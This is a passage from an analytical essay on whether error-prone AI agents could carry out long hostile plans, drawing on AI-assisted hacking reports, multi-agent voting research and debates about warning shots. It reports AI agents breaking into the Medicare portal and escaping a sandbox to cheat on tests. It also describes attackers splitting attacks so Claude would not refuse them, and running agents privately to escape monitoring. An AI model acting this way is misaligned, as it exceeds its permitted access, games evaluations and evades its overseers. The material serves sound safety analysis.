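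Some of Anthropic's evidence about who the operators were came from their work schedule. According to Klein, they mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday.

### Doubts about the evidence

Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little for anyone to check. Reports on hacking campaigns usually include indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, which other organizations can look for in their records. Anthropic's report included none. Murray pointed out that defenders therefore could not tell whether the same group had attacked them. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and laboratories.

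Others doubted how much the AI had contributed. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had to step in or how reliable the results were. Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why attackers should get what they want from these models 90% of the time when everyone else has to put up with refusals and nonsense, as reported in PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. LeCun publicly disagreed with Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*.

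Part of the answer to Tentler's question is that the 80% to 90% figure is Claude's share of the work, including work that failed, and not how often the attackers got what they wanted. They got into a handful of the thirty organizations they targeted and had to check everything Claude told them.

That figure is still open to doubt. PC Gamer noticed that Anthropic's full report applied it to "tactical operations", while the company's shorter summary applied it to the whole campaign. The difference matters because the tactical work excludes the human labor of building the software. Anthropic also based the estimate on the pace, number and pattern of requests. By that measure, any program that sends several requests per second, including an ordinary scanning tool, will account for most of the activity. If Claude mainly ran such tools faster than people could, the campaign is weaker evidence about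 what an error-prone AI agent can achieve.

Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, and corrected this error the next day.

### Later evidence

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, published in June 2026, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared the group behind the campaign with others among 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, and the group scored 100. It had used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had used at least as many. The group stood out because it got Claude to link the stages of an attack with little human help. They also wrote that it had broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. All three work for Anthropic, so their analysis adds detail but does not independently confirm the original report.

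The campaign was also unusual for its time. Only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5%) had used Claude to move between systems inside a network. Most hackers used it to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malicious software.

By September 2026, Anthropic had reported that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organizations, and Anthropic describes thefts or break-ins at three of them, or about 6%, although there may have been others. In another case, agents did nearly all the work of stealing access to more than 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours.

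Some of these attackers used software for part of the checking. The criminal who attacked the AI companies used a system that retested each finding before adding it to a report. A group linked to Russian intelligence used agents to monitor whether security products had detected its malware, and to change the malware until the products no longer detected it. The security products thus gave the group a clear error signal.

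The people involved were also careless. One French-speaking operator, who ran a large system for collecting stolen passwords, exposed the address of a server used in the operation and several of the keys that controlled it.

The September report was better received than the 2025 report. Security experts largely praised it, and it included indicators of compromise, according to Martin (2026) in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*. Microsoft had separately investigated the Russian group's attacks on hotel Wi-Fi and linked them to the same intelligence service. This outside evidence makes Anthropic's description of the 2025 campaign easier to believe, but it does not show how much of that campaign's work Claude did.

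### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without any attacker directing it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the incident using documents that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian agency, then hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

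OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). His government plans an AI safety regulator that could fine companies that don't report such incidents quickly.

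The agent could cause this harm without being reliable. It was competent enough to break in, and its error was to treat a break-in as an acceptable way to do research. OpenAI runs its agents so often that even very rare behavior is likely to appear. If each run had a one-in-a-billion chance of ending in a break-in, a billion runs would have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

Human mistakes then delayed the response. OpenAI had documented the breach by August 12, almost two months after it happened, following a review of billions of past runs. It didn't tell the Australian government until September 10, when it emailed an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody saw the message for a day and a half. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. A single break-in among billions of runs was much harder to spot than the 2025 group's thirty attacks, which Anthropic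 caught because they produced sustained activity.

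## Groups of AI agents that check one another

The hackers who used Claude in 2025 had people review its findings, and some later attackers handed part of that review to software. Organizations check work on a larger scale by having colleagues inspect what others have done. If groups of AI agents could check one another's work, they could finish long plans despite a high error rate per step, and an attacker would need few human helpers.

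### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tested the idea on the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so ten disks take 1,023 moves and 20 take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution could usually manage five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

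Meyerson and colleagues used a new call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, as the agent for each move. The agent received the previous move, the current position of the disks and instructions for finding the next move. These were to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that did not involve it. The agent replied with its move and the new position, which went to the next agent. No agent saw the rest of the history.

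Several agents attempted every move, and ordinary software, which does not miscount, compared their answers. It accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other. If each agent independently has a chance e of being wrong, the worst case is that all wrong agents give the same answer. Swapping the right and wrong votes in any sequence that the wrong answer wins produces a sequence that the right answer wins. The winner always has exactly three more votes, so the wrong result is (e/(1 − e))³ times as likely as the right one. At a 1% error rate, the wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 moves, compared with about once in 3,400 in a simple majority vote of three agents. Waiting for a lead works better because the software asks for more votes whenever the agents disagree.

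For s steps and a required lead of k votes, the chance of getting every step right is

1 / (1 + (e/(1 − e))^k)^s

If agents that each err on 1% of steps vote on every step until one answer leads by two votes, they have a 90% chance of finishing 1,000 steps without an error. A lead of four votes is enough for a million steps, and a lead of five for a billion.

GPT-4.1 mini got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong, so on its own it would have made about a thousand errors in the 20-disk puzzle, which takes about a million moves. If a move is accepted only once it leads by three votes, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run. The agents solved the puzzle without an error.

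Each move needed at least three answers, or more than three million in all, but few moves needed many more than three. Larger models would have cost thousands of dollars more even if they had never made a mistake. Giving each agent a longer stretch of the puzzle would also have been expensive, because two agents rarely write the same long list of moves unless both lists are perfect. At a 1% error rate, the cost formula that Meyerson and colleagues derive puts stretches of 100 moves at 2.7 times the cost of single moves, and stretches of 1,000 moves at about 23,000 times.

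The software also threw away any answer that was too long or in the wrong format. About a tenth of the longest answers were wrong. More importantly, such answers tended to be wrong on the same moves. When the software tried to repair badly formatted answers instead of throwing them away, the first two agents were both wrong more often than they would have been if their errors were independent.

One move took 18 votes to decide. Some agents had read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, so they thought a large disk was on top and chose the same illegal move. But they wrote down different positions after the move, so the software counted their answers as different, which probably helped the right answer win.

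The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The agents did not have to plan, because they already had a working procedure. Each move has one right answer, and a few lines of text describe everything the next agent needs to know. Because the rules are known, Meyerson and colleagues could also measure the error rate on a sample of moves and choose the size of the lead before they started. They concede that a short computer program could solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether agents can follow a long plan.

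In a separate small test, agents did the planning for multiplication problems. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the group solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.

### Mistakes that win the vote

Voting fails when the most common answer is wrong. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested the same voting rule on a puzzle in which the player swaps two blocks of colored pieces on a line by sliding and jumping them. OpenAI's o4-mini got nearly every move right, but in the larger puzzles it got a few particular moves wrong more than half the time. With 11 pieces in each block, which takes 143 moves, the voting agents solved the puzzle in 76% of runs. They solved it in 16% of runs with 12 pieces and in none with 13, which takes only 195 moves.

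Suppose each agent gets a move right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. If the agents vote until one option leads by three votes, they choose the right move only 23% of the time, and requiring a longer lead lowers that chance further. A single move of this kind can stop a plan, even if the agents are reliable on all the others.

As a partial remedy, Pushkin and Abbé had the model play eight moves ahead when the first votes on a move disagreed. It did this from both the current position and the previous one, and they then counted votes from these longer attempts. A wrong move often leads to a visible contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to go back and change it. With this method, o4-mini solved the 13-piece puzzle in 76% of runs.

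Another possible remedy is to use voters from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistake. In one set, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the wrong options. In a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

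Models from the same company agreed more often than others, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Some of the agreement may come from the questions, since most good models would choose the same tempting wrong option, or the same correct answer that the key marks as wrong. Whatever its cause, the agreement makes models worse at checking each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others, it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models weaker than itself.

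Pushkin and Abbé's newer results are more encouraging for mixing models. In their puzzle, different models struggled with largely different moves, so a mixed group might have outvoted some of the errors that made o4-mini fail. They compared only a few models on one puzzle. Still, the two findings are compatible if models trained on much the same text share false beliefs more than they share slips in keeping track of a position. In that case, a mixed group would be good at catching slips but bad at catching mistaken plans, like the control-room operators who noticed their own slips but needed an outsider to see a wrong diagnosis.

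### A team at an X-ray beamline

Laboratory problems are less tidy than puzzles. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) had a team of agents run experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory's synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays. The agents mapped how tiny rods arrange themselves in thin films. A lead agent assigned work to specialists that operated the instrument, analyzed the data, chose where to measure next and reported the results. One scientist directed them through three sessions totaling more than 50 hours.

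An AI system then identified from the transcripts who had introduced, caught and fixed the error in each correction. In the three sessions, 59% to 68% of corrections involved at least two participants, and 40% to 55% involved more than one AI agent. In 7% to 13%, a single participant made, caught and fixed the error. The other corrections fit neither group, probably because the record did not identify who made the error or because nothing needed fixing. About a third of all corrections concerned a mistaken statement, such as a misread result, and required no change to the code or settings.

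The lead agent introduced about half of the errors and caught nearly as many, including many of its own. The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text, but the agents' errors that the scientist caught accounted for 18% of all corrections in the first and third sessions and 8% in the second.

The scientist mostly caught errors by noticing when the results made no physical sense. In the third session, the lead agent confirmed that the team could take measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart. The scientist saw from a plot that the points were still on a 0.05 mm grid, because the program was not applying the setting. The scientist also noticed that the measurements had drifted toward the wrong structure, and that the analysis had assigned directions to patterns with no valid signal. The agents were good at finding faults in code and logs, and they also corrected the scientist's slips, such as a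 wrong data folder and a number that was off by a factor of ten.

This looks a lot like social correction, but the study covers one scientist at one instrument and counts only the errors that somebody caught. It therefore cannot show what share of its errors a team corrects.

Wang and colleagues' study is limited because it covers only failures. They had an AI system annotate 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. In 72% of these runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In 31% of runs, something flagged that the work had gone off course, but no response removed the error. The errors typically entered less than a fifth of the way through, so the agents usually had time to notice them.

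This sample leaves out runs that the agents rescued, and the other leaves out errors that nobody caught. The true share of errors that teams of agents repair could therefore lie almost anywhere between what the two samples suggest. Wang and colleagues suggest that an independent judge could catch most of the errors if its only job were to look for evidence the agents had not used. This role is similar to that of an auditor in an organization.

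### Ten thousand agents and a proof checker

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, is the largest example of a group of agents producing something that a program could check. In September 2026, Quanta Magazine reported that about 10,000 agents, running on an unreleased OpenAI model, had proved that the equations can "blow up". According to OpenAI's account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his AI blog, the agents found the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them, and sent 2.7 million messages in that time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours rewriting the proof in Lean and checking it.

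Axios reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 170 billion on other problems that OpenAI was trying at the same time. Willison calculates that all 300 billion would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which would make the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million.

Most of the 2.7 million messages presumably produced nothing useful, but a failed attempt used only computing time. It did not alert an opponent, use up materials or make later attempts harder. In the repeated-tries formula, the chance that a failure ends the campaign was zero. Lean would also have rejected an invalid proof, so nobody had to trust the agents. A person only had to check that the statement in Lean was the one mathematicians wanted proved.

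However, the agents seem to have used Lean mainly at the end. If so, they spent 88 hours sorting good ideas from bad ones by other means, and their success is some evidence that a large group can correct its own reasoning. It is weaker evidence that they could do so from scratch, because OpenAI began the effort after its researchers heard rumors that two of the famous open problems had been solved. A dispute over credit concerns whether the effort drew on other mathematicians' unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

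Most plans have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. Some steps have a partial one, since agents can try a stolen password or run a program's tests. But a group of agents has no such test for whether a supplier believed their cover story. Ten thousand agents voting on the question would have the same few emails to go on as one agent. If they sent another email to test the story, a mistake in it could lead the supplier to call the police.

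### Splitting a long plan

Groups of agents usually divide the work, and according to one 2026 argument, this makes a long plan less likely to succeed. The argument relies on Hamilton's finding that an agent's hazard rate falls as a task goes on. Each agent is most likely to fail at the start, so a plan split among ten fresh agents has ten risky beginnings instead of one.

Suppose a plan is four times as long as the agent's 50% horizon, and the shape parameter k in Hamilton's curve is 0.7. A single agent finishes the plan 16% of the time. If ten agents each take a tenth of it, each has a 69% chance of completing its piece, but all ten succeed just 2.6% of the time. Over ten independent tries at the whole plan, the chance of at least one success is 83% for the single agent and 23% for the team.

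The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if nobody checks a piece before the next one begins. If someone can check, the team only has to redo the pieces that fail. Each piece takes 1.4 tries on average, so the team does about 1.4 times the work of a perfect run. The single agent needs about six tries at the whole plan, which is more than four times the team's work. It also needs a check to know which try succeeded. The argument therefore holds only when nobody can judge the pieces separately or redo them.

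It also assumes that working on a task makes an agent less likely to fail, but differences between tasks could produce the same falling curve. Suppose an agent always completes the same third of plans and always fails early on the rest. Its hazard rate would fall steeply, but ten fresh agents dividing up each plan would also complete that third, provided that every piece of a manageable plan is manageable. GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many of METR's tasks suggest that such differences explain at least part of the curve.

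Experiments with puzzles support both sides of the argument over splitting a task into separate calls. Pushkin and Abbé found that models generally did better when a fresh call handled each move than when one call handled many, because a long history seems to confuse them. On the larger puzzles, though, GPT-5.2 did better when one call made several moves, because after one correct move it tended to keep making correct ones. The argument against splitting relies on this effect, which was weaker in o4-mini.

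Agents can also fail when they hand work over to one another. The calculation includes this by counting coordination, including handovers, as another task almost as long as the plan itself, which cuts the team's chance of success from 2.6% to 0.5%. But the difficulty of a handover depends on the plan. In the Towers of Hanoi, the next agent needs to know only the position of the disks, while an agent that takes over a half-finished fraud has to know who has been told which lie. If each handover has a 5% chance of losing something essential, a plan with nine handovers has only a 63% chance of avoiding such a loss, even if every agent does its own piece perfectly.

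Meyerson and colleagues see a safety benefit in splitting a task among many agents. An agent with one small job needs little information and little access to other systems, so its owner can restrict and audit it more easily, and a small model may be enough. But an attacker could use the same design. An agent that sees only one harmless-looking step has less reason to refuse it, and the hackers of 2025 had already built software that divided their attacks into separate tasks. An attacker could also escape an AI company's monitoring by running the agents on private computers. Anybody can download GPT-OSS-20B, the model that Meyerson and colleagues expected to be cheapest for their puzzle.

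## Where the comparison with humans holds and where it fails

The people and AI systems in these cases all made errors, but some had many more attempts than others, and some faced far worse consequences when someone noticed their errors.

| Case | Kind of plan | Tries allowed | Cost of a visible error | Who corrected errors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline flights | Routine work in the open | One per flight | Usually nothing | The crew and air traffic controllers | Fewer than one error in ten million ended in a fatal crash |
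| Apollo | Open project with irreversible steps | Several missions | Delay and money, sometimes lives | Engineers, contractors and flight controllers | Six Moon landings, three deaths |
| Cortés in Mexico | Open war | One expedition, which could survive lost battles | Men, supplies and allies' confidence | Allies who replaced his losses | Conquest |
| Narváez in Florida | Open conquest | One expedition | Men and supplies that nobody replaced | Nobody | Four of about 300 who marched inland came back |
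| Madoff | Secret fraud | One | Arrest, if anyone checked | A small staff of accomplices | At least 16 years, then collapse |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Secret attacks | A dozen or more | Almost nothing until 1995 | Almost nobody | About two dozen deaths, far fewer than it wanted |
| Hackers using Claude | Secret break-ins | About 30 at once | Loss of their accounts | The hackers, at fixed review points | A handful of break-ins |
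| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents | Open search for a proof | As many as the budget allowed | Computing time | Other agents and, at the end, a proof checker | A proof in 88 hours |

The successful actors could carry out every step their plan needed, and their errors either did little damage or lost them something they could replace. None of their successes depended on making few errors. Narváez could not replace his losses, and nobody in Aum had the skill to make a working biological weapon. Madoff met both conditions for decades, but his plan had no point at which he could stop.

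The comparison holds in that an AI agent would have to meet the same two conditions as a person. But eight cases are too few to prove a rule, and what counts as success depends on the aim. The table also includes no AI system that secretly pursued a long, hostile plan of its own, so we can only reason about such a system from cases that resemble it in some respects.

### Error awareness

People seem to notice more of their own errors than AI agents do. In laboratory studies, people caught most of their slips, while the agents that Rahman and colleagues studied rarely noticed a mistake unprompted. People also tend to know where they are weak. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) observe that someone who makes calculus mistakes is also likely to answer calculus questions with "I don't know", so others know to check the work. They write that language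 models are just as confident when they are wrong as when they are right.

However, people are poor at noticing errors when nothing signals that something is wrong, as with the nurses who missed all their own medication errors. A plotter in an unfamiliar field gets little feedback, so a person's advantage there is probably much smaller than in a cockpit.

An agent can also make up for poor error awareness by making fewer errors. Suppose, for illustration, that a person repairs 85% of their errors and an agent repairs only 30%. The person lets 15% through and the agent 70%, so the agent would be equally reliable if it made errors a little over a fifth as often. So if an agent can do the work at all, poor error awareness makes success harder but does not rule it out.

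### Social correction and secrecy

Other people often catch what an individual misses, as the scientist at the Brookhaven synchrotron did when the AI agents' results made no physical sense. Groups of AI agents can also check one another, and did so well on puzzles with clear right answers. These checks help less when the agents share a mistaken belief, and the models Kim and colleagues tested often made the same mistakes.

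Human checkers also share errors. Reviewers at three organizations missed the mismatched switches in Apollo 13's oxygen tank, and SEC staff failed in several inquiries to ask whether Madoff was trading at all. But people differ in profession and experience, so an organization that wants a fresh opinion can hire someone with different training. Copies of one AI model all learned from the same data.

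People who plot in secret lose most of this help. Aum's members could not ask an outsider why their attacks kept failing, and Madoff could not let an honest accountant look for mistakes in his records. An AI agent plotting against its developer likewise could not ask the developer's engineers to fix a fault in its plan, or show the plan to experts who might report it. Such an agent is therefore more comparable to human conspirators than to airline crews.

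The agent might have one advantage over human plotters, because it could get help by starting more copies of itself instead of recruiting people who might go to the police. Those copies would add little independent judgment, though, and they would normally run on computers whose owner can read what they write. Some copies might also refuse to cooperate. In 2025, hackers had to mislead Claude about their purpose to get its help.

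### Institutional redundancy

Schneier and Sanders list some of the checks that organizations have developed because people make mistakes. Casinos rotate dealers, who make mistakes if they do one task for too long. Hospital staff mark the correct limb before surgery and count the instruments afterwards. Accountants use double-entry bookkeeping, and appellate courts review lower courts' decisions. An AI agent in an ordinary job benefits from many of these checks, but an agent working against its employer would have to do without them or build its own.

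An AI agent can easily copy its files, restart from a saved state and run many attempts at once, but physical backups are much harder to get. Apollo 13's crew survived in a second spacecraft, which copying software could not have provided. An agent that needed laboratories, vehicles or weapons would have to buy them, steal them or persuade people to provide them, and each attempt would give someone another chance to notice.

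Cortés could succeed without an institution behind him because the Tlaxcalans replaced his losses. An AI agent would also need some source of reserves. The lack of an institution is therefore a weak objection to a plan that the agent can carry out on computers, but a much stronger one to a plan that requires controlling physical resources for many years.

### Whether AI errors are of another kind

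Schneier and Sanders argue that AI mistakes differ from human ones in their strangeness rather than in frequency or severity. People usually make mistakes at the edge of what they know, in clusters, and more often when they are tired or distracted, so others can guess where the mistakes will be and check there. A language model, they write, might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. A business that uses one for advice therefore has to check that it handles basic concepts, such as what money is, as well as questions about profits.

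If they are right, we cannot rely on safeguards designed around human mistakes to catch AI ones. They propose training models to make more human-like mistakes and building new checks suited to the odd ones. One such check, which people would not put up with, is to ask a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combine the answers.

They also concede that people share some of these odd weaknesses. Small changes of wording can change a model's answer, just as they can change people's answers to opinion polls. Some tricks that get a model to break its rules, such as pretending to be someone else, often work on people too. Others, such as spelling out a dangerous request in pictures made of typed characters, would not fool a person.

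Later evidence contradicts their January 2025 essay's claim that AI errors are spread evenly. GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many of METR's tasks and o4-mini's repeated mistakes on a few puzzle moves suggest that AI errors do cluster, though often in places where a person would not expect them. For example, an office would not have a procedure for the error made by the agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner" instead of finding the colleague of that name.

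Clustered errors hinder a plotter more than scattered ones, because voting and repeated tries remove only scattered errors. The strangeness that Schneier and Sanders describe is therefore a problem mainly for people who want to rely on AI or supervise it. It makes an AI plotter less likely to succeed only if the strange errors are also hard to repair or likely to attract attention.

### Random and systematic failure

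Research that separates random from systematic errors could help to settle this. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong outcome or by being "a hot mess" that does not consistently pursue anything. They put the same question or task to a model at least 30 times. If it gave the same wrong answer each time, they counted the error as systematic, which statisticians call bias. If its answers varied, they counted the variation as random error, or variance. The total is

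error = bias² + variance

"Error incoherence" is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its errors are entirely random.

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, a Chinese open model. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI would behave in situations that matter for safety. On all of them, the random share of the error was higher where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions tend to need more reasoning, they also compared different attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were less consistent than shorter ones but about as accurate.

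Making the models larger had mixed effects on how consistent their errors were. On easy questions, larger versions of Qwen3 had more consistent errors, but on the hardest ones the random share of error stayed the same or rose slightly. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to copy, one step at a time, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their systematic error fell faster than their random error. They took this to mean that the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

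The researchers concluded that advanced AI may be more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. In their summary of the paper, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They add that AI could still consistently pursue a bad goal if its developers mistakenly trained it to.

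Critics replied that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, imagined a model with very little random error and even less systematic error. It would almost never fail, but it would count as extremely incoherent because nearly all of its errors would be random. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

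High error incoherence, meaning that a large share of a model's error is random, need not mean that the model is confused. Suppose a model answers a two-option question wrongly a fraction q of the time. If each answer is scored as 1 for the option chosen and 0 for the other, and error is the sum of the squared differences from the correct answer, the average error is 2q. The model's average answer puts 1 − q on the right option and q on the wrong one, so the squared bias is 2q². Bias therefore accounts for a share q of the error, and the random share is 1 − q, which is the model's accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time has an error incoherence of 0.9, and one that is always wrong has an error incoherence of 0. Real tests have more options and combine many questions, so the relationship there is looser.

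RobertM also argued that the measure cannot show whether a system's aims are consistent or how much power it has. An AI that reliably outwitted people could score as more incoherent than they do. One of the researchers agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing word, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead, and accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for very capable systems. According to the revised summary, the measure describes what kind of errors a model makes, not how many.

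*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the main finding because a long chain of plausible reasoning can probably justify more of the answer options than a short one can. If so, the questions would make longer attempts vary more, whatever the model. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question does not rule this out. This possibility matters a great deal for a theory of how AI models work but less for whether a long plan succeeds, because a real plan also includes questions where plausible arguments can support several answers.

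The finding does not clearly make a deliberate AI plot less likely to succeed. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the random error fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the systematic error did not change. An agent whose failures on long tasks are mostly random would therefore gain a lot from repeated tries and from checks by copies of itself. Hägele and colleagues point out that this is often impractical because an agent cannot undo its actions. For example, an agent trying to break into any one of thirty companies may easily overcome a random failure, but a random failure in a message to a supplier could ruin its plan.

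### Whether anyone would trust an unreliable system

An agent that could carry out a catastrophic plan would still need money, access or authority. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that unreliable systems will not get these, because a system will have to perform reliably on less critical decisions long before anyone gives it access to consequential ones. In their example, if a robot asked to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it before it ever gets to run a factory.

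They support this with the history of self-driving cars. Waymo introduced its cars cautiously and now leads the industry, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think existing controls, from financial rules to safety regulations, would also make it harder for a misbehaving AI to cause a catastrophe. An AI system might behave well only until it gains power, but they regard this as an engineering problem and expect advances in AI to help people detect such deception.

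Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's other examples are less reassuring. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases, because it relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that the market did little to make social media companies careful, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular product.

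If a system completes 300 tasks without a serious error, we can be 95% confident only that such errors occur on fewer than about 1% of tasks. Showing with the same confidence that they occur on fewer than one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tasks without a serious error. AI agents can do that many tasks and human employees can't, so in principle a company could test an agent far more thoroughly than a new employee. But the result would apply only to similar tasks, and only if the agent behaved the same way when it was not being tested.

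Bernie Madoff's years of reliable work in his legitimate brokerage business led people to trust him with money, which he then stole. A record of competence is weak evidence that a person is honest, and there is no obvious reason it should be stronger evidence that an AI system is.

The argument also covers only power that people choose to give. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal had no permission to do so, and neither Cortés nor the hackers of 2025 waited for anyone to trust them. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that better security is the defense against such intrusions, whoever the attacker is. That is reasonable, but safety then depends on how strong the defenses are rather than on people refusing to trust an unreliable AI.

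### How many tries an AI would get

Another argument is that, even if an AI might seize power, it would get very few tries. On this view, if an AI system tried to take over and failed, everyone would know, and governments would shut down similar systems. In the repeated-tries formula, c, the chance that a failure ends the campaign, would be close to 1. An AI with a 5% chance of success per try would then have about a 5% chance overall, however many tries it had planned. It would have to be very reliable to be likely to succeed, and a failed attempt by one careless agent might ruin the chances of more capable ones.

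*Preparing for a warning shot* gives reasons to expect a clumsy early attempt. Developers replace their models often, so a model that expected its successor to have different goals might act before it was ready. Models are also much better at some things than at others, so one might overrate its chances because it thought it had a skill it lacked. If each of 100 hostile systems had a 3% chance of striking far too early, the chance that at least one did would be 95%. But that assumes the systems judge independently, and copies of one model might all make the same estimate.

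Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, considers the first moment, if there is one, at which AI systems could kill or disempower everyone if they tried. He distinguishes the case in which one AI could do this alone from cases in which several could do it, either by coordinating or by all seeking power within a short period. In the last case, an alarm raised by the first attempt might come too late to stop the others.

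Others doubt that a useful warning would come at all. *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?* argues that few systems would be strong enough to frighten people but too weak to succeed, and that such a system would probably realize this and wait. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, similarly argues that a superintelligence would not make clumsy mistakes that let people stop it at the last second. A visible disaster would therefore come from a much weaker system, and AI companies could blame it on misuse or on the AI not being intelligent enough.

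Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people would learn much from a failure. After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA's engineers could work out the probable causes because they understood every part of the spacecraft. AI developers cannot trace a model's misbehavior to a particular part, so they retrain the model until the behavior becomes rare. Defenders who do not understand an attacker's failures lose much of the advantage of learning from them. A commenter on *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* adds that people who promise to worry after a "warning shot" mean only that they will worry after whatever event worries them, so a given failure may convince nobody.

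An incident in 2026 tested some of these claims. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and agents in the test tried to cheat. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that they broke out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw in a service for downloading approved software. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they found information that improved their scores.

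OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from the company's own disclosures. On May 26 a team saw an agent using the internet without permission and did not shut anything down. On June 27 an alert led staff to about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, including login details and ways of breaking into systems. The staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5 another alert showed that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI took partial measures and resumed the tests two days later. The break-in ran from July 10 to 13 and involved 700 agents. OpenAI found the last of the models still running on July 29, 64 days after the first warning.

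Inside the company, c was close to zero for weeks. The agents' errors and intrusions were visible in the records, as one would expect of a large group that has to communicate, but the people who saw them did not treat them as a reason to stop. The response outside the company was stronger, though it came only after the agents had harmed another company. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and attorneys general in several states opened inquiries.

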